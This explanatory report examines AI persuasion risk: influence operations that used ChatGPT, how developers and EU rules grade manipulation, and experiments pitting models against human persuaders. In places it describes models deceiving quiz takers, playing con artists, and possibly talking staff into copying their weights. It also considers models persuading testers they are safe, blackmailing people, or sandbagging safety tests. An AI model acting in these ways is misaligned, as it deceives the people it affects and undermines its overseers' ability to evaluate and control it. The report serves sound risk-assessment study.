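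Finally, people may learn to distrust AI persuasion. In an earlier experiment, ChatGPT was less persuasive when people believed it was politically biased. A company caught steering its users could also lose them. But trust can grow with familiarity. In the first four weeks of the study by Velez and colleagues, before the assistant began arguing about basic income, participants' average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Distrust protects people only if they notice the persuasion, and a fraudster may need to fool each victim only once.

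None of these experiments tested flooding social media with AI-written posts, which is the cheapest form of mass persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that this could have similar effects on a much larger scale. The best evidence about it comes from campaigns that companies have detected.

### What monitoring after release can reveal

Developers can look for misuse among their own users, and OpenAI relies more on such monitoring than on pre-release tests for persuasion risk. On 8 October 2026, it published *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, about two groups of ChatGPT accounts it had banned, one from Russia and the other from Iran.

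The Russian group ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for and seem to have produced most of its published research themselves. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false stories drew enough attention that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

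However, the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). A persuasion test would not have measured this help with office work. The reports also gave investigators an unusual view of the operation, and Huo (2026) notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that they provided information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

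The Iranian group invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The group also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

This contrast is evidence against the simplest version of the scale argument. The easily produced comments went almost unnoticed, while the articles reached established outlets after the operators had built false identities and won over editors. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also reports that, of the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that got their material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

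Such reports are good evidence of what people use a model for, and can also show how far material spreads. OpenAI grades spread on the Breakout Scale, from 1 to 6. It placed the Russian operation in Category 5, its highest rating for any operation it has disrupted. It placed the Iranian articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a fake institute whose social media posts received few views, though related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put this campaign at the lower end of Category 3.

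Views and followers are rough measures of only the first two terms of the chain. Two million people may follow an outlet without reading a particular article. Those who do read it may already agree with it, in which case it can do little to change their opinions.

The operators' own accounts of their success are no more reliable. In one case, they claimed to have used a fake official email address to tell schools in Lima to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, but OpenAI found that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, perhaps to impress their superiors.

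Monitoring also covers only the operations that a company detects on its own service. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer has no account to ban, and careful operators are harder to catch. We therefore can't tell from the 30 exposed operations how many exist, and those 30 may not be typical.

Investigators also cannot attribute all of an operation's influence to AI. OpenAI says that the Russian and Iranian operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before modern AI, except that AI made some of the work easier. To estimate the harm the model added, investigators would need to know what the same people would have achieved without it.

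Above all, the reports have no control group. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian articles became more frequent after the war between the United States and Iran began in 2026. The war itself was probably changing many readers' opinions at the time. The accounts described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* posted comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. If more people came to believe this, they might have been reacting to their own bills rather than to the comments.

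Even with a suitable control group, researchers would need to know how many people had seen the material. Economists sometimes calculate a persuasion rate, the share of people persuaded among those who were exposed and would not have acted anyway. They divide the difference in behaviour between two groups by the difference in their exposure, then divide again by the share who would not otherwise have acted. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of how politicians assign blame, applies this method to political donations. The estimated change in donations implies a persuasion rate of 0.94 per cent if the rhetoric reached everyone who could have been exposed to it, but about 9.45 per cent if it reached only a tenth of them.

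## How developers and regulators grade persuasion risk

Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone can count how many people it persuades. In December 2023, OpenAI published a four-level scale of persuasion risk to help with that decision. It dropped the scale 16 months later, and developers and regulators still have no common replacement.

### Grading a model by the persuasion it makes cheap

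OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to tracking four risks, which were persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. OpenAI graded a model's persuasion risk by the most persuasive human content the model could match. It reasoned that strong persuasion normally takes a lot of work, such as a campaigner talking to one voter at a time or a team producing a polished podcast, but that once a model can do as well, anyone can have as much of it as they like at almost no cost.

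This reasoning covers the cost of producing persuasive content but not the cost of getting people's attention, which made up nearly all the cost of a conversation in the estimates by Chen and colleagues.

At the low level, a model could persuade people about as well as a poor-quality article. OpenAI saw little danger in this, because such articles are already common and have little effect. Researchers could test for this level by randomly assigning people to read the model's text, a poor article or something unrelated. The result would depend on the choice of article, so researchers would need to use several.

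At the medium level, a model could match typical human persuasion, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. OpenAI compared this to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce, which would be useful to biased journalists, election campaigns and ordinary fraudsters. Researchers can also test for this level, as Salvi and colleagues did by having people debate either GPT-4 or another person. But an article and a conversation may not be equally persuasive, so a model could match one but not the other.

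At the high level, a model would be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. OpenAI didn't give an example, but presumably meant someone like a popular president or the leader of a mass movement. No experiment can compare a model with such a person, because leaders get their influence from their office, reputation, supporters and press coverage, often over many years. Researchers could compare a model's text with transcripts of a leader's speeches, but anonymous transcripts would leave out most of what made the leader influential.

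OpenAI reserved its top level, critical, for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. The boundary between medium and high therefore decided whether the company could release a model, but OpenAI had no practical way to test for the high level. The gap between the two levels was also very wide. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that AI changed opinions more than champion debaters did, which put those systems well above a typical conversation partner but didn't establish whether they were anywhere near a national leader. OpenAI itself described its thresholds as speculative.

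OpenAI also listed tests it might use, several of which measured actions rather than opinions. They might check whether a model's messages increased donations to charity, got people to install a browser extension or tricked employees into entering their passwords on a fake site. Another test involved a long relationship with a digital "friend". Others concerned OpenAI's own staff, such as whether a model could talk them into copying its weights to a new location. These tests were closer to severe harm than most experiments researchers have run since. But the list was only illustrative and had an X in place of every score, so it didn't establish how many employees a model would have to trick to count as high risk.

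### The grades from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5

OpenAI published persuasion grades for several models in 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text | Borderline medium | Trials with people, compared with professional articles |
| GPT-4o, voice | Low | Trials with people, compared with human speakers |
| o3-mini | Medium | Rated replies and simulated games |
| Deep research | Medium | Rated replies and simulated games |
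| GPT-4.5 | Medium | Two simulated games |

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports the human trials. For text, OpenAI compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers. The AI was not more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of 12 comparisons. Two equally persuasive sources would each be expected to win about six, so three wins are no evidence of an advantage unless the margins were large. However, the medium level required a model only to match typical human content. A model that came close to professional writers would arguably have met that standard easily, whereas OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o met it marginally. The company had set its pass marks in advance, which is good practice, but the card's account of the trials doesn't include them.

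To test voice persuasion, OpenAI recruited more than 3,800 people in American states where one party was almost certain to win the Senate race, and asked which party they would prefer. Recordings of the AI had 78 per cent of the effect of recordings of a person, and conversations with the AI had 65 per cent of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later, the effects of both had practically disappeared. They faded much faster than in the experiments on policy opinions, where about a third of the effect or more remained after a month. One possible reason is that most people's choice of party is firmer than their view of a particular policy.

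OpenAI graded the voice version low, although another assessor might have called 78 per cent "comparable" to a person and graded it medium. OpenAI used a model's highest category grade as its overall grade. GPT-4o was low risk in the other three categories, so its medium grade for text persuasion was enough to make it a medium-risk model.

The evidence had changed by early 2025, when OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* graded that model medium risk for persuasion before any safeguards. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, which covers a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, describes a test based on the Reddit forum Change My View. Models wrote replies to existing posts, and human raters scored these and real users' replies from 1 to 5. When an AI reply was paired at random with a user's reply, the AI reply had the higher score about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. OpenAI described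 this as the 80th to 90th percentile of humans.

The raters judged only how persuasive a reply seemed, and the people who wrote the posts never saw the AI's replies. Still, if the ratings are taken at face value, a model whose replies usually beat a randomly chosen human reply is more persuasive than "typical" human content. OpenAI graded the model medium because the scale had no level between a typical person and a national leader.

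OpenAI also argued that deep research was too slow, expensive and wordy for a mass campaign. That is a sensible point about risk, but it doesn't fit the scale. The scale was built on the assumption that a model would make persuasion almost free at any level of ability, so OpenAI's assessors had to consider cost separately.

For GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) reported only two tests, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, both with GPT-4o as the target. In MakeMePay, where the model plays a con artist, GPT-4.5 received money in 57 per cent of games, often by asking for just two or three dollars. Deep research received money in 36 per cent of games but collected more in total. In MakeMeSay, where the model tries to get its target to say a codeword, GPT-4.5 won 72 per cent of games and deep research won 24 per cent. Both models received the same grade despite this threefold difference.

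In less than a year, OpenAI had gone from trials with thousands of people to two games between language models. It graded the risk as medium throughout, but because the tests had changed, the unchanged grade is not evidence that the models had stayed equally persuasive. OpenAI seems to have been dissatisfied with the tests too, and wrote that it was reconsidering its approach because the real risk also depends on how people personalise content, how widely they distribute it and how often others see it. The influence campaigns it had detected often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence, which neither game tests for.

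### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its main safety policy's list of risks to assess before releasing a model. That policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out five criteria that a risk must meet for the company to track it. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of persuasion with these criteria. The last column of the table gives one, based on the evidence in earlier sections.

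| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How persuasion compares |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A path by which frontier AI could cause severe harm | Easy to describe for fraud or incitement to violence |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Weak, because most tests measure opinions or use simulated people |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Possible, but a rigged election counts only if it leads to such losses |
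| Net new | Impossible at that scale or cost, or for that person, with the tools of 2021 | Fraud and propaganda are old, but cheap conversation with millions of people is new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it | Often slow, but sometimes hard to reverse |

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but didn't say which criterion they failed. The same sentence refers to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so they may have failed the severity criterion. That threshold is high. A fraudster who took $5,000 from each victim would need 40 million victims to cause $200 billion of damage. The definition counts only deaths, injuries and financial losses, so it leaves out the damage to democracy that most worries many researchers.

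The same document created "research categories" for risks that could contribute to severe harm but need more study before anyone can test for them rigorously. OpenAI put nuclear weapons there, along with models that deliberately underperform on safety tests. If its main problem with persuasion had been measurement, OpenAI could have put persuasion there too, but it didn't. Other research categories do cover two related abilities, tricking people as part of a long cyberattack and deceiving the people or systems that oversee a model.

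The company gave several reasons for handling persuasion elsewhere. It bans the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and it looks for influence operations among its users. It also argued that many persuasion risks need solutions from society as a whole, and gave as examples its support for state laws on labelling AI content and its work with C2PA, a group that develops technical standards for recording where digital content came from. Such records could help people recognise a forged video, but they would do little for someone persuaded by what they know is a chatbot.

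OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels for all risks at the same time, saying they had not affected its decisions in practice. This is easy to believe for persuasion, because OpenAI could release a model rated at either level and had rated none higher.

### Objections to the removal

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune magazine in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research centres, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion could be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried that companies might drop risks from their policies just as their models came close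 to posing them.

Radsch's objection is a strong argument against judging persuasion by its average effect, which can hide serious harm to a few people. But the old scale had the same weakness, because OpenAI defined its lower levels by how well a model matched ordinary human content, without specifying the audience. Restoring the scale would not have protected children unless OpenAI had also changed the tests. The timing only loosely supports Bogen's concern. OpenAI's models had improved on some persuasion tests, but nothing OpenAI published suggests that one was about to reach the high level.

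Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe described the change more neutrally, as a move from treating persuasion as a core risk to treating it as a matter for society, regulators or OpenAI's usage rules. An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that the company's terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with persuasion. The researcher said persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than helping someone with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon.

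The most detailed criticism came from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had regarded the inclusion of persuasion as a strength of the original policy, because similar policies at other companies left it out. He judged that persuasion had failed the last of OpenAI's new criteria, "instantaneous or irremediable", which he traced to Meta. OpenAI also credits Meta's policy as an influence on its criteria. Mowshowitz accepts part of the logic, since a company can worry less about a harm that people can correct once it begins.

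Mowshowitz argues that persuasion can keep people from correcting its effects. People who discover a data breach want to fix it, whereas people who have been persuaded of something may not want to change their minds back. A sufficiently persuasive model might convince its testers that it was not dangerous. Mowshowitz doubts that society could cope with a model at OpenAI's old critical level, even with advance warning, and thinks the problem would begin well below that level.

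This argument is sound for a model that can persuade almost everyone, but experiments so far suggest that current models are far from that. In the study by Costello and colleagues, people whom a chatbot had persuaded of a conspiracy theory changed their minds again after one corrective conversation. But they had that conversation because they were in a paid study, and might have avoided it otherwise. So the harm from today's models may be reversible but still go uncorrected. Mowshowitz argues more broadly that a company should track a risk before it becomes serious, and a criterion based on whether today's harms can be reversed is poorly suited to that.

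### How European rules brought manipulation back

While OpenAI was revising its policy, the European Union was drafting its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Goldman and Kahn reported complaints from some members of the European Parliament that the latest draft had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final Code is stricter and includes harmful manipulation among the four risks that providers of the most capable models should always assess.

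For each of these risks, the Code asks companies to define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond what the company's model has reached. A company can use other criteria for some risks, but not for these four. It must therefore state in advance what level of manipulation ability would concern it, as well as promising to watch for manipulation.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires every provider of such models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To penalise a company for testing poorly for manipulation, the Commission would have to decide what an adequate test is, and researchers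 have not agreed on that.

OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of the EU Code and a Californian law on frontier AI, and kept its Preparedness Framework alongside it. The Preparedness Framework still excludes persuasion, but the newer one brings it back as harmful manipulation. The new policy describes this risk as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples.

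It also sets a much lower bar for severity. The definition of serious risk includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A fraud that took $5,000 from each victim would need 200,000 victims to meet that threshold, rather than 40 million. But many small frauds by different criminals might not count as a single incident, however large their total losses.

The document has three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At the first, a model offers little more than public sources, or slightly helps experts. At the second, it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. At the third, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or, with the right equipment, carry out the whole process itself. The eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed that testing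 for these abilities is difficult, but each tier at least describes something a tester can look for.

The document contains no risk tier for manipulation, although OpenAI writes that "this risk tier" may change substantially and that its approach "remains exploratory". OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but not for manipulation. The early stage of the work can't fully explain these omissions, because OpenAI also calls most of its work on loss of control exploratory and still defines three tiers for it.

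A rough tier for manipulation would not be hard to write. It might roughly follow the form of the second biological tier and describe a model that lets an inexperienced fraudster deceive as many people as an experienced one. Researchers could test part of this with harmless tasks, such as getting volunteers to install an app, as Gressel and colleagues did. The results would be imprecise, but the biological trials also give imprecise results.

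OpenAI says it doesn't rely on such tests because safeguards around the model, particularly monitoring after release, may deal with manipulation better. Its reports on Russian and Iranian operations partly support this, since they exposed uses that a persuasion test would have missed. But monitoring starts only once people are using the model, so it can't inform the decision to release the model.

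The document doesn't appear to meet the Code's requirement for measurable tiers, but OpenAI describes it as the public summary of a fuller framework for the EU, so the company may have given regulators more detail than it published.

### Google DeepMind's exploratory threshold

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety policy, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it was adding a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own. It calls such thresholds critical capability levels.

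In version 3.1 of the policy, from April 2026, a model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must result from interaction with the model, and it must be reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

This wording excludes a model that changes opinions but not behaviour, and one that occasionally has a dramatic effect on someone but can't do so systematically. The reference to interaction also seems to exclude forged documents and fake news articles, because their readers never talk to the model. Yet influence operations, which often spread such material, are OpenAI's first example of harmful manipulation. Two companies can therefore both say they assess harmful manipulation while looking mainly at different things.

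Google DeepMind also gives no figure for a "substantial" change or for harm on a "severe" scale, and the entry for this level doesn't list the high-stakes contexts. The company says only that its alert thresholds are based on test results, expert opinion and other information, and it expects to revise the whole level.

Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. Google DeepMind set one for weapons and another for models that might undermine human control, but none for manipulation. A model that could defraud people on a moderate scale would therefore not reach any threshold in the policy, though Google's ordinary safety rules would still apply.

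For each level, Google DeepMind recommends how well the industry should protect a model's weights from theft. For manipulation, it recommends "security level 2+", which takes a basic standard developed by RAND, a research organisation, and adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. It says stricter security isn't justified because harm from manipulation tends to develop slowly and society can defend itself, so the benefit would not outweigh the harm to innovation.

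The first reason is more convincing for propaganda than for fraud, which can be completed in an afternoon. The second depends on people noticing that someone is manipulating them, and in several experiments, such as the shopping study by Salvi and colleagues, most did not. Still, the recommendation is no weaker than the one for biological weapons, which is also level 2+ because the company reasons that the people who would benefit most from a stolen model probably couldn't steal it. The company recommends higher levels only for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

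Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas where the company thinks severe risk is most likely to arise. Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its tests of models such as Gemini 3 Pro on its experiments with people, including those by Akbulut and colleagues. These experiments are a firmer basis than simulated games because the participants were human and some of the measured outcomes were actions.

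Deciding whether those results meet the threshold still takes a lot of judgement. In the investment task, a model told to manipulate led about ten more people in every 100 to stake a bonus than information cards did. That is a noticeable change in behaviour, and finance is arguably a high-stakes context. But the stake was only one dollar, and the model had no clear effect on spending in the other tasks. Assessors could reasonably disagree about whether these results are an early warning or a reassurance, and the wording of the threshold would not settle the disagreement.

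An assessor would also have to decide which result to use. In the same task, the odds ratio was 4.76 for strengthened beliefs and 1.52 for staking money. A company with an alert cutoff of 3 would flag the first result but not the second. The threshold requires a change in both beliefs and behaviour, which suggests using the lower figure, but only if a staked dollar is a fair substitute for severe harm.

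### Other developers

xAI, which makes the Grok models, puts manipulation in the same group as weapons. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company assesses "dual-use" capabilities (those with both helpful and harmful uses) in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. It treats these separately from the model's behaviour, such as whether it goes along with malicious requests. The distinction is useful because refusals can hide a model's ability.

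The Shanghai AI Laboratory's approach is closer to OpenAI's original idea of grading models on a scale. It sets a yellow line that serves as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. A model below the yellow line is suitable for routine release with monitoring. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards, and if a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its release or development. In 2025, the laboratory placed most of the models it tested between the two lines for persuasion and manipulation, while none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks.

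That result looks more alarming than OpenAI's medium grades, but the two are hard to compare, partly because the laboratory counted even tiny shifts as successes. A stricter measure might have put some of the same models in the green zone. OpenAI also considered models graded medium safe to release, whereas the yellow zone calls for extra precautions.

The table compares the policies.

| Policy | Place of manipulation | Main evidence | Published threshold |
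|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Excluded since April 2025 | Monitoring of users | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | One of four serious risks | Monitoring after release | None |
| Google DeepMind | One of three kinds of misuse | Experiments with people | One exploratory level, without figures |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | One of several frontier risks | Conversations with people and simulated voters | Yellow and red lines |

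Under these policies, developers could treat the same model very differently. Suppose a new model is excellent at writing false news stories but no better than its predecessors in conversation. Google DeepMind's manipulation level would probably not apply to it, since readers of the stories don't interact with the model. OpenAI would regard the stories as a possible influence operation, but would mostly look for them after release. If the model were instead unusually good at gaining lonely people's trust and then persuading them to hand over their savings, it would fit Google DeepMind's definition better, provided the expected harm was severe enough. OpenAI's definition might cover it too, but OpenAI's examples are all political.

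## What a superhuman persuasion threshold would require

OpenAI reserved the top level of its 2023 scale, "critical", for a model that could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief that went against their "natural interest". OpenAI called this a superhuman persuasive threat that could be used as a weapon to control nation-states, extract secrets and interfere with democracy. It promised to stop developing any model that was still critical with safeguards in place.

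Two months before OpenAI published the scale, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on social media that he expected AI to achieve superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). Altman didn't define the phrase, so nobody can say whether the forecast came true. If superhuman persuasion means beating skilled people in a typed argument about policy, AI can already do that, but no experiment has shown anything close to OpenAI's critical level. By October 2025, Altman was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover (Conversations with Tyler, 2025, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*).

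### What OpenAI's definition leaves open

"Almost anyone" could mean 90 per cent of people or 99.9 per cent. The difference matters most when a persuader needs several particular people to agree. Suppose five officials must all approve an order and a model approaches each separately. The chance that it wins over all five is about 3 per cent if it can persuade half of all people, 77 per cent if it can persuade 95 per cent of people, and 95 per cent if it can persuade 99 per cent.

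Extracting a secret is easier, because one person is enough. If ten employees know a password and the model has a 10 per cent chance of getting it from each, it has about a 65 per cent chance of getting it from at least one. Both calculations assume that each person decides independently. In practice, someone who reported the attempt would put the others on guard. Still, a model could extract secrets, one of the harms OpenAI listed, long before it could persuade almost anyone.

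The definition also doesn't specify how far the action must go against a person's interests. Buying a lottery ticket goes against most people's financial interest, but millions of people do it without a chatbot persuading them. Handing over a pension is a much larger loss. A usable threshold would have to specify the action and compare the result with how many people take it without AI persuasion.

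OpenAI didn't explain whose account of a person's "natural interest" should count. Of the standards discussed earlier, regret works especially badly, because the more completely a model persuades someone, the less likely they are to regret what they did. Asking people beforehand what they would refuse to do is more workable, despite its faults.

The amount of contact matters too. A model that can persuade people in ten minutes is more dangerous than one that needs a year, but OpenAI gave no time limit. More contact doesn't always mean more persuasion. In the eight-week experiment with a secretly biased assistant, Velez and colleagues used people's earlier chats to predict how often the assistant would find an opening to discuss basic income. The third of users with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their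 opinions moved no further. However, these were mostly passing remarks. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive chat, so the experiment is weak evidence of what weeks of determined argument could do.

Finally, a threshold has to specify what the model may do besides talk. A model with access to a bank account or someone's private emails could bribe or blackmail people as well as argue with them. Many people would do an unpleasant task for enough money or reveal a secret under threat, so if those methods count, a model might reach the threshold without unusual skill with words. El-Sayed and colleagues exclude coercion from their definition of persuasion.

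### Better than an ordinary person

Beating an ordinary person is a much lower standard. Early comparisons often used human persuaders who had little reason to try hard. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI with human persuaders who were paid for success. The main experiment was an online quiz with 1,242 participants, 354 of them persuaders. Each quiz taker answered ten questions with two possible answers and earned more for correct ones. Some chatted with a human persuader as they answered, some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 took the quiz alone. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

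Participants chose the answer Claude recommended 67.5 per cent of the time and the answer a human recommended 59.9 per cent of the time. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when the recommended answer was right and 10.3 points when it was wrong.

These percentages overstate the effect of persuasion, because people get some questions wrong without being misled. People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 62.4 per cent when a human argued for the wrong answer and 55.1 per cent when Claude did. Claude's deception therefore led to about 15 fewer correct answers per 100 questions, roughly twice the drop caused by human deception. But that was only about a fifth of the answers people would otherwise have got right, and they risked losing only part of a small bonus.

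Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz, by about a point per question, from about 13 points at the start to about 4 by the tenth question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. People who had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its later recommendations 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. They may have learned to distrust Claude. They may also have known more to begin with, but people with human partners showed no similar drop.

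In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 was not clearly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first experiment, although it was better at deceiving people. So by early 2025 some models could beat paid but untrained persuaders, at least in a short quiz, while others had no clear advantage.

### Better than experts

In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues compared GPT-4's messages with those of professional political consultants. The 4,955 American participants read messages for or against three statements about vaccine mandates, deportations and whether elections are rigged. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4's messages moved opinions 3.0 points further than the consultants' did when supporting a statement, and 2.4 points further when opposing it.

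GPT-4's advantage came from positions associated with the American right. It was 6.3 points more persuasive than the consultants when arguing against vaccine mandates, but roughly level with them on all three positions associated with the left. The consultants may have had less practice at making right-wing arguments, so a different group of experts might have matched GPT-4 on every position.

The 2026 experiments with champion debaters are much stronger evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking with a person or an AI. The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human persuaders. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition,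 including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research, and the best could win £1,000. The third group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations.

The table shows how far each group moved opinions on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved them.

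| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters spent about eight hours practising with the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. The best individual moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

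AI won largely because it was fast. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Anyone who used AI to persuade people would also benefit from its speed, so the advantage is real. But the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner who could paste in prepared answers might have closed some of the gap.

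AI was also better than human canvassers at raising money. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers whose firm had spent seven years fundraising for that charity.

AI has therefore met the expert standard for changing policy opinions and soliciting very small donations in typed conversations between strangers. The researchers did not test experienced salespeople or negotiators, who might do better, or persuaders whom the participants already knew and trusted. A skilled person might also have more of an advantage face to face.

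These results are still far from an ability to persuade almost anyone. Among participants who initially opposed the position they heard, 48 per cent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with people. More than half therefore did not switch sides after talking with AI, although they had nothing to lose by switching. Among people who answered a follow-up survey, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

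### Better than a campaign

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments. In the first, even the least persuasive model, Grok 4, raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots averaged 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video. That estimate came from an earlier study and was adjusted for differences between the two studies' participants.

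The second experiment used newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, but no videos, so the direct evidence that AI is more persuasive than advertising comes from one video on one issue and four models available in August 2025. In the earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues, older Claude models only matched campaign videos. If the studies are comparable, AI became more persuasive than the advertisements within months.

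However, people spent longer with the chatbots. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chatbot wrote 614 words, which take two or three minutes to read. The chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive on college fees but took at least twice as long, so the video may have been more persuasive per minute. That matters to a campaign that has to pay for people's attention.

An advertisement is also only a small part of a campaign, which repeats its messages for months, sends people to knock on doors, seeks endorsements and tries to influence the news. To compare AI with a whole campaign run by people, researchers would have to let AI run the campaign in some randomly chosen towns and people run it in others, then compare the votes. This would interfere in a real election, and nobody has tried it.

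### What a test of "almost anyone" would take

Suppose researchers choose 59 people at random, and a model persuades every one of them to take a certain action. If it could persuade only 95 per cent of the population, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent, and the chance would be lower still if it could persuade fewer. The researchers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the model could persuade at least 95 per cent of the population.

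To show that at least a share *p* of the population would comply, researchers need *n* people in a row to comply, where *pⁿ* is less than 0.05. That means 299 people for a share of 99 per cent, and 2,995 for 99.9 per cent.

An AI could get a perfect score even if some people can resist it. If 1 per cent of people would always refuse, the chance that a sample of 59 includes none of them is 0.99⁵⁹, or 55 per cent. In a country with 50 million adults, that 1 per cent would be 500,000 people, and might include many of those a hostile persuader would most need, such as security staff trained to be suspicious.

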